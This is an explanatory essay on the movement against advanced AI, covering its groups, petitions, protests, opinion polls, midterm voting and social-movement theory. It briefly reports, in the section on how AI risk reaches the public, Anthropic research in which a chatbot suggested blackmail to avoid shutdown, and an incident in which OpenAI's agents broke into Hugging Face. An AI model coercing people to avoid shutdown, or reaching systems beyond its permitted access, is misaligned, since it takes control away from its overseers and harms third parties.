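# Coalitions against advanced AI: how activists, publics and governments organise to resist or contain it

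## Who opposes advanced AI and what they demand

Opposition to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the organised effort to slow, restrict or stop its development. It became a public movement in 2023, in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. By late 2026 it included AI researchers, trade unions, religious bodies, parents' groups, climate campaigners, artists, members of the US Congress and some employees of the AI companies. Their main target is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Opponents differ in their politics and often in their concerns. Some expect AI to kill everyone, while others mainly want the companies to pay for the songs and novels they train on.

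A coalition is a set of separate groups that keep their own aims but coordinate on at least one shared demand. Signing a petition does not make people a coalition, because it commits them to nothing afterwards and most of them never meet. Two groups formed a small coalition when they organised a march in London in February 2026. PauseAI wants a halt to frontier development, while Pull the Plug, a new group, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. They planned the day together, and neither gave up its own programme. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the marchers that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put the turnout at about 300 at its peak, which is small for London but far above the few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before.

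The difference between signing a statement and joining a coalition is not always clear. The unions and religious bodies that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) only signed a text, but they signed as organisations, which can go on working together. States can form coalitions in the same sense, as 20 countries did when they jointly called for control of the technology.

### What they fear

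The most sweeping fear is that AI will cause human extinction or that humanity will permanently lose control of its future, both usually called existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued in TIME in March 2023 that a sufficiently intelligent system would not stay inside computers for long. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them, and he argued that the system could use such a service to build artificial life. If somebody builds too powerful an AI under present conditions, he expects everyone to die soon after. His argument is about a future system's behaviour, and no existing system could confirm it. Some insiders share the fear. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* collects their statements, including one by Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team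 at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

The other fears are closer to daily life. The campaign group Irreplaceable says on its website that AI is already taking jobs, making children less safe and driving up electricity bills. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* takes the fear about work furthest. It objects to the industry's goal of building machines that can replace all human labour, and doubts that making them obedient would help in a world full of despots. Better safety engineering would not resolve that objection, though it might resolve Yudkowsky's.

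Concerns about concentrated power, surveillance and war tend to come together. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, has campaigned for years against AI in policing and weapons. In the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, said that people should not trust the industry's billionaires to regulate themselves, but should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. PauseAI members protested at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024, after the company dropped a rule against military use of its models.

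Parents' and children's groups point to harm that has already happened. Brooke Istook, who heads the child-safety group Heat Initiative, cites chatbots that pushed children towards suicide and tools that turn children's ordinary photographs into sexual abuse images. Artists object more narrowly to the use of copyrighted work to train models without consent or payment. About 800 of them, including Cate Blanchett and the members of R.E.M., joined a campaign against the practice in January 2026. The News International's *Artists launch ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ campaign against AI use* reports that they want licensing agreements, stricter copyright enforcement and a right to opt out. A company could meet all these demands without limiting the capability of its models.

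Data centres also draw opposition, including from people who live near them, because they use a great deal of electricity and water. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) recorded a sign reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers" outside OpenAI's San Francisco office that October. Protests now normally bring opponents of data centres together with people who worry that AI could cause human extinction. In *Michael Trazzi's Quick Takes*, Michaël Trazzi, who organises marches on AI companies, relays a description of one march where half the participants came from the circle that worries about extinction and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups".

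### What they ask for

The mildest demand is disclosure. In the US Congress, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to publish safety plans and report on their models and on incidents. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the bill as a real attempt but noted that it sets no maximum level of catastrophic risk that companies must stay under and would permanently override state laws.

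A stronger demand is for rules that a company must satisfy before it releases a model. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls for licensing, independent safety tests and liability to be in place before AI companies sell shares to the public. It argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the damage afterwards. Since nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe, it concludes that only regulation in advance is adequate.

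Other demands concern the speed of AI development. A pause, freeze or moratorium is a halt until stated conditions are met, while a ban has no set end. Some people ask only for the ability to pause. In July 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on a letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, thezvi) noted that Anthropic endorsed the letter. This endorsement suggests that a company could agree to the request without giving up much.

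Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, has one demand, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). It wants the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. Because no laboratory would have to pause alone, the usual excuse that stopping would only put a company behind its rivals does not apply. The group tells supporters that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would be open to such a deal. The difficulty is that a credible pause would require some way for each laboratory to check that the others had stopped.

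Others want development halted first. At a Washington conference covered in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has a process for reviewing models. He also called for a complete ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Two months later, four advocacy groups asked a California court to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports the groups' argument that building systems with a known catastrophic risk is already illegal, as a public nuisance. Stop AI goes furthest and wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas.

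A group's fears are a poor guide to its place on this scale. Stop the AI Race, PauseAI and Stop AI all start from the risk of extinction, but Stop the AI Race asks for a conditional promise, PauseAI for a treaty and Stop AI for a permanent ban. Tactics also influence what groups demand. Fournes has written that PauseAI organises around a pause partly because a movement needs "one clear, concrete, defensible demand". He thinks the lasting result is a large body of people who understand the risk and would also support other measures, such as an international AI agency.

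### The main campaign groups

The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and two colleagues founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute wrote both of the open letters described below. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of AI, but some years later it turned to making AI safe. It now argues for an international agreement to postpone superintelligence, for decades if necessary. ControlAI, a London nonprofit, lobbies legislators for much the same thing.

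Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It wants to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leadership (da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). Activists in Oakland, California, formed Stop AI in 2024. They practise civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of them for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Stop AI headed a July 2025 press release "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" (Stop AI, 2025). In April 2026, PauseAI US and Stop AI had to answer questions about their rhetoric after someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

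Trazzi, a former AI researcher, became known in 2025 for a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office and has since led Stop the AI Race marches in San Francisco. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable, the newest and broadest group, in August 2026 under the slogan "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out yearly steps from recruitment in 2026, through the 2028 elections, to binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. The group's independence is disputed. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a hostile account, reports that it discloses no donors, pays organisers $2,000 a week and shares a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk. Paid organisers are common in politics. The lack of donor disclosure is a stronger objection, because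 it leaves outsiders unable to judge how far the campaign is a grassroots one.

### The 2023 pause letter

Most of these groups formed after the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 appeared. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key developers, and governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety rules that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked governments for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm, among other measures. Its demands were narrower than its reputation suggests,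 as the Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

The letter drew 31,810 signatures. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers; Stuart Russell, author of a standard textbook on AI; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Signatories had different reasons. Musk spoke of existential risk, and the psychologist Gary Marcus of machine-made propaganda. Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company, signed even though he doubted that six months was the right idea.

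The letter calling for a pause drew objections from opposite sides. Yudkowsky thought the pause should be indefinite. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper the letter cites as support, said the letter overlooked people AI was already harming. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

No laboratory paused in response. A year later, the Future of Life Institute observed that the companies had instead put vast sums into infrastructure for training still larger models. Musk had predicted as much when he signed. The design of the request probably contributed, because the pause was supposed to cover everyone but each company had to decide alone, with no way of knowing what its rivals would do. Trazzi's conditional pledge seems meant to fix this problem. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the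 letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. That claim is generous to the institute's own work but has some basis, given how many campaigns followed.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's second attempt, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, was much shorter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Unlike the first attempt, it set no deadline, named no model as a threshold and addressed nobody in particular. According to the preamble, the organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that each opponent would know the others exist.

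Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement's release to 22 October 2025. The signatories were much more varied than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, five Nobel laureates and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The total number of signatures is less clear, because the Future of Life Institute shows 71,390 on the statement's own site, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, and 134,015 on its main website. The two figures probably come from different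 dates.

Even supporters disagree about what they signed. A Bloomberg headline called it a ban, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium. Russell said it was neither "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. It belongs with the moratoriums because it includes conditions for its own end. But the text names nobody to judge when scientists agree or when the public has consented, and a moratorium that no one has the authority to lift could last as long as a ban. The scope is also loose, since the preamble refers to AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, and Hardin's announcement refers to "most" of them. A regulator who used Hardin's wording would have to step in sooner. This looseness was useful in a statement of opinion because it allowed both Bannon and Rice to sign, but a legislator would have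 to settle all these questions.

### Chronology, 2023 to November 2026

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI, and the Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on extinction risk.
- November 2023: PauseAI protests outside the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
- 13 May 2024: protesters in thirteen countries call for a pause before the AI summit in Seoul.
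- 2024: activists in Oakland form Stop AI.
- September 2025: Trazzi protests outside Google DeepMind in London.
- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute releases the Statement on Superintelligence.
- January 2026: about 800 artists join the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign.
- February 2026: PauseAI and Pull the Plug march together in London.
- March 2026: unions, religious bodies and campaign groups endorse the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and nearly 200 people join a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco.
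- 10 April 2026: an attacker tries to firebomb Altman's home.
- 11 July 2026: about 400 people march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco.
- 28 July 2026: news breaks of the letter in which 1,134 AI company employees ask for tools to slow development.
- 28 August 2026: Irreplaceable launches.
- 15 September 2026: the Pro-Human Assembly meets in Washington.
- 20 October 2026: Irreplaceable leads a walkout across 50 US cities and campuses.
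- 3 November 2026: the United States holds its midterm elections.
- 12 November 2026: four advocacy groups sue five AI developers to freeze new models.

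## How AI risk reaches the public: events, media and opinion

Few people can judge for themselves whether a frontier AI model is dangerous, so most rely on journalists, campaigners, scientists and AI companies, who disagree with one another. Long before ChatGPT, researchers who studied oil spills, nuclear accidents and similar hazards developed theories of how a technical danger becomes a public issue, but these theories only partly fit AI.

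### From an event to a public issue

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland describes focusing events, which move an issue up the public and political agenda. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at about the same time. Officials and companies therefore have no time beforehand to decide how to present it. Groups that had been losing the argument can use the event as proof that policy has failed, while defenders of the policy try to dismiss it as a freak accident. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

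In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk, a theory of why some hazards that experts consider minor cause huge public reactions while serious ones, such as radon gas in houses, cause hardly any. The process starts with an event, or just a report of one. Scientists, reporters, officials, activists and friends pass the news on, each choosing what to stress and what to leave out. Heavy coverage can raise alarm even when it is accurate, and so can dramatic wording or an open quarrel between experts. People also judge what the event means for the future. They learn little new from a train crash, but they take a small accident in a technology they do not understand as a sign that worse may follow. They then decide who is to blame and whether the people in charge deserve trust. The reaction can spread to sales, regulation and even other technologies. The reactor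 accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no known deaths, yet it brought stricter rules and higher costs to the whole US nuclear industry.

The way someone presents AI research to the public can affect how many people hear about it. Anthropic published research in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about it that flopped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

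People also disagree about who is to blame for the backlash against AI. After the attempt to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a Newsweek panel that AI executives had themselves reinforced people's fears by warning publicly about job losses and other risks (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

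AI has produced few events that meet all of Birkland's conditions. Most of its harm so far is gradual or scattered, as when chatbots harm teenagers in separate households. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was sudden and suggested that worse could happen, but it left no injured people or damaged town to film. Data centres are buildings that people can see and stand outside, which may be one reason why so much anger about AI is directed at them.

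The word "amplification" implies that a risk has a true size, which the public then gets wrong. Engineers can roughly estimate the risk from a reactor using failure rates, but nobody has comparable data for human extinction caused by AI. The theory can therefore help researchers trace how alarm about AI spreads, but it cannot show that the alarm is excessive.

### What people think of AI

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and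 52% since (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The jump fits the amplification theory, since in 2023 ChatGPT spread, GPT-4 appeared and the pause letter made headlines, though the survey cannot separate their effects. The theory is harder to reconcile with the next three years, when the overall share of worried people did not rise despite more news coverage and campaigning. The coverage and campaigning may have made the same people worry more, but Pew's question does not measure how strongly anyone feels.

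NBC News (2026) found a similar mood when it interviewed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026. Of these voters, 26% felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. AI's net rating was worse than that of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and slightly better than the Democratic Party's. The risks of AI outweigh the benefits according to 57% of the voters, and 34% said the opposite. Many of the critics must be users, because 56% of the sample had used a tool such as ChatGPT in the previous two or three months.

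Voters are gloomier about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* reports a November 2025 poll of 1,005 registered voters, in which 50% thought AI was good for day-to-day life but only 37% thought it was good for society. Most (58%) expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates within five years, yet most employed voters were not worried about losing their own job.

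Support for regulation is broader than dislike of the technology. In a 2025 survey of about 3,100 US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites another 2025 survey, in which more than 70% of likely voters favoured a role for state and federal regulators. These answers do not show that people support a pause, a much larger demand, or that they fear extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

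Americans are also unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. In that 2025 survey, concern was as high in Italy as in the United States, at 50%, but the median country was at 34% and South Korea was at 16%.

Attitudes to AI are favourable in parts of Asia. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 cited an Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that AI products and services do more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos runs these surveys online, and its respondents in less wealthy countries tend to be more urban and better educated than the population, so the real gap may be smaller, but it is still too wide to treat American opinion as representative of the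 world's.

### How much AI weighs in votes

An issue's salience is how much it affects people's choices, as distinct from what they think of it. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, reports disagreed sharply about AI's salience. NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) used exit polls to argue that data centres had been a top issue. But Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told the Newsweek panel that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

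The two-thirds figure doesn't show how opinion of AI affected votes, since a voter can think AI harmful and still choose a candidate because of the price of petrol. The figure is also weak evidence that opinion turned further against AI during 2026, because NBC's 57% in March came from asking registered voters about risks and benefits, while the exit poll asked actual voters about harm and help.

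The figures on votes differ mainly because pollsters asked about them in different ways. Exit pollsters asked voters how large a factor data centres were in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% called them crucial and another 33% a major factor, or 56% in all. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share at over half.

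But voters can and do call many things a major factor. Roughly nine in ten told CBS News (2026) that government corruption was one, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that in a separate survey, the AP Voter Poll, more than half of voters considered corruption crucial, over twice the share who said the same of data centres in the NBC poll.

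Other questions allow only one answer. When NBC News asked in October 2026 for the most important issue facing the country, 3% chose AI data centres. Cygnal's 1% for AI seems to come from a similar question, though Mills does not quote the wording. Both results are compatible with the 56%, since most people who took data centres into account cared more about something else.

Analysts later adjust early exit-poll numbers to match the election results (Edwards-Levy, 2025, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*). Such an adjustment would not close a gap between 3% and 56%.

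Some surveys cannot show how much AI matters to voters because voters could not choose it as an answer. NBC News left it off its list of issues in March 2026. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's results for six issues, led by the economy at 39%. These add up to 100%, so CNN apparently left AI out too. Napolitan News Service (2026) avoided this problem with an open question, asking 2,000 registered voters in February 2026 to name the most important political issue in a few words. AI did not get its own category in the results, although climate did, with 1%.

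The exit-poll question on votes concerned data centres, not AI in general, and people can oppose a data centre for reasons unrelated to what its computers run. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% raised environmental damage when explaining their view and only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. The 56% figure therefore probably overstates how many voters had AI itself in mind.

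Reason argues that data centres mattered more to voters than the 3% figure suggests. It says that hardly anyone would have named them as the top issue in 2024, so even 3% is a rise, and that voters who chose the cost of living may have been thinking of electricity bills. Reason also concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centres, which left voters with less to choose between. This seems plausible, and it would apply to AI more widely, since voters who cared about AI had no obvious party to reward. In NBC's March poll, 20% trusted Republicans more on AI, 19% trusted Democrats more, and 33% thought neither party would do a good job.

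AI ranks low even though many voters hear a lot about it. Narrative Strategies (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 1,033 registered voters in June 2026 and found that 48% had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs, though the sample was not random. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

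Sanders and Schneier had predicted in March 2026 that AI would matter more to voters as its economic effects grew. They doubted that complaints about dignity or authenticity would matter much politically, and expected populist anger at the wealth and influence of technology companies to matter more. The election results were more consistent with that expectation than with public fear of losing control of machines. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said the voters he heard felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about one specific thing that AI was doing.

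### Paying for attention

Safety groups have started to pay for public attention that events have not brought them. For about a decade, wealthy donors mostly funded research and efforts to persuade elite institutions, but some of the money now goes to people with large audiences. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme launched in 2025, and plans to spend $100,000 a month on it, according to its website. In Berkeley, California, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society, including job losses and catastrophe.

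ControlAI has drawn far more views by paying other YouTube channels than by posting on its own. All the videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million.

People can watch a warning without believing it, so view counts measure only exposure. Hank Green, the SciShow creator who made the sponsored episode, said afterwards that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, though he takes the other views seriously. Some of the sponsored videos leave out extinction and instead explain how researchers measure AI progress, or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly. That makes them easier to defend as education, but makes it harder to know what the sponsors got for their money.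 Experiments provide better evidence that such messages can change minds.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of these campaigns often argue that attention is limited, so every headline about extinction takes some away from discrimination, misinformation and other harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various dangers.

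Reading the catastrophe headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, as it would have if the critics were right. Participants in general worried much more about the immediate harms than about the existential ones, which agrees with the Seismic Foundation's ranking.

The experiments are large and answer the claim well for individual readers, but they do not test whether years of such coverage would have a different effect from a few headlines. They also measured worry, and a person can add a new worry without giving up an old one, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, says the money on both sides of the fight over AI safety has polarised the field and undermined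 policy when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Hoes and Gilardi's results neither support nor refute this complaint, because their experiments did not test how institutions divide their time and money.

### Moral panic and marketing

In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account, a moral panic begins when the media exaggerate a fairly minor incident. Public figures then condemn some group as a threat to society's values, experts offer remedies, and the authorities bring in controls that often outlast the scare. Reason magazine applies the term to the revolt against data centres. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, apply it to alarm about AI as a whole. The people who raise the alarm in Cohen's cases are outsiders to the thing they condemn, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the main sources of the AI catastrophe story are the heads, chief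 scientists and investors of the companies building the technology.

They think this serves the companies. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation also implies that it is enormously powerful, which raises its market value and helps justify more capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules. They add that "AI" covers many unrelated technologies. Protesters who attack it as a single, autonomous force reinforce the companies' description of their products and divert attention from the people who decide how to build and use particular systems.

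A panic is outrage far in excess of the actual harm, so part of this argument depends on how serious the risk is, which is the question in dispute. Luccioni and LaCroix regard existential risk as inflated, and if they are right, the alarm is a panic. If Yudkowsky or Hinton is right, the public is not alarmed enough. The way the alarm spread does not show who is right, and neither do the motives of the people who spread it, since a company may profit from a warning that is true. Much of the public's worry is in any case about jobs, which companies are openly trying to automate.

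The claim about marketing is easier to check against what the industry does, but the evidence is mixed. Super PACs, US political committees that may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates, have used money from Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump to attack the safety movement. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now has his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. The companies' allies would be unlikely to fight the alarm if it were simply good for business. Still, the alarm might impress investors while putting off voters, and it might help one company at the expense of others. The super PACs accuse the safety movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, which took early investment from two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic replies that all AI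 companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories. But he sees "a real risk" of many people in the movement being too friendly with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt them. A group's proposals are a more useful test than its motives. A campaign that asks only for disclosure does the companies little harm, and they could welcome the publicity it brings. A ban on superintelligence would harm them much more, even if the warnings had raised their share price.

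## How alarm turns into organised protest

In the United States, 52% of adults, or well over 100 million people, are more concerned than excited about AI, yet the largest marches against it in 2026, in London and San Francisco, drew a few hundred. Part of the gap exists because many worried people do not want AI development halted. But social scientists have argued for decades that turnout would be low even if everyone strongly wanted the same thing.

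### Why most worried people stay at home

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the best-known reason why people who are alarmed may still not protest. If campaigners win safer AI, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing to help. One more marcher hardly changes the odds of success, but she still gives up her time. Her own gain from going is roughly p × B, where p is the chance that her presence makes the difference and B is what success is worth to her. If p × B is less than the value of the time she gives up, she does better to free ride, or leave the work to others.

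Even people who fear extinction can have little self-interested reason to protest. Suppose that one extra marcher lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100 million, and that she values her own survival at $10 million. Her expected gain is ten cents, less than the bus fare. If she values the survival of all eight billion people as highly as her own, the expected gain is $800 million, and she should obviously go. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure how much one marcher changes the risk, but they suggest why protest against extinction might attract a small number of unusually altruistic people and few others. Even committed people hold back. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) describes AI safety advocates who feel great urgency but are far less willing to take drastic steps.

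Olson thought a group could avoid the free-rider problem if it was small enough for each member's share of the benefit to outweigh the effort. The handful of leading AI companies fit that description much better than the public does. A large group can instead offer something that only participants get, such as a wage or companionship. Emma, a 28-year-old London bartender, had never taken direct action before she helped to disrupt a technology industry dinner in autumn 2026. She told the Guardian, in a report reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, that she wanted to show people they need not feel powerless. Feeling less powerless is also a reward that only participants get.

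Real people watch each other when deciding whether to march, whereas Olson's marcher decides alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this mutual influence in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

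If the one person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, somebody would still start, but nobody would join a single protester, so the protest would stop at one. An observer would see an uprising in the first square and a single protester in the second, even though the two crowds have almost identical feelings.

More generally, if F(r) is the share of people whose threshold for joining is no higher than r, a protest that starts from nothing stops growing at the first level where F(r) = r. Granovetter also modelled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation was just under 12.2, about six people joined, and when it was slightly larger, nearly everyone did. The size of a protest is therefore weak evidence of how many people share its aims.

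According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Alistair Stewart organised the first protest by PauseAI's British branch in 2023, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Joseph Miller, who now runs the branch, was the only other person who came.

The economist Timur Kuran argued that people often hide unpopular views to protect their jobs or reputations, so everyone underestimates how many others agree. Once a few people speak out, it becomes safer for the rest to do so, and public opinion can seem to change overnight although private opinion has hardly moved. Kuran used this to explain why the east European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

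Mowshowitz applied a closely related term to the autumn of 2026 in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, but the idea fits only part of what happened. Americans had been telling pollsters for three years that they felt a general unease about AI, so they were not hiding it. The belief that AI might kill everyone is more embarrassing to admit. Chris, a 33-year-old at a London march, said "I know it sounds very crazy and very science fiction" before explaining it, and gave only his first name to the Anadolu agency, Yeni Şafak's source. A warning from an insider may have made such people more willing to speak, but it may also have persuaded people who had never thought about the matter. Sign-ups would rise in either case, so a rise does not show which happened.

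### What organisers and friends add

These theories begin with individuals and leave out the people who recruit them. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that there is nearly always enough discontent to support a movement, and that its growth depends more on money, staff and organisation.

Dutch researchers Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied how potential participants dropped out at each step before a 1983 demonstration in The Hague against cruise missiles. About three-quarters of the people they interviewed in one community sympathised with its aims. Many of these sympathisers had heard an appeal to take part, but only about 10% of all interviewees wanted to go, and about 4% went. Organisers could reduce several of these losses, for example by reaching more sympathisers or arranging buses. Friends also affect who takes part. Doug McAdam compared volunteers who went to Mississippi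 for the 1964 civil rights campaign with applicants who withdrew. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went had more ties to other volunteers.

AI campaigners recruit through existing networks in much the same way. Some members of Pull The Plug came from the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. People signing up for Pull The Plug's next march, planned for 5 December 2026, can join a climate, trade union, student, anti-racist or LGBTQ+ bloc (*Sign Up to March Against The Machines*). A bloc of fellow students may well attract a student who would not march with strangers.

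### Sign-ups after Coxon's warning

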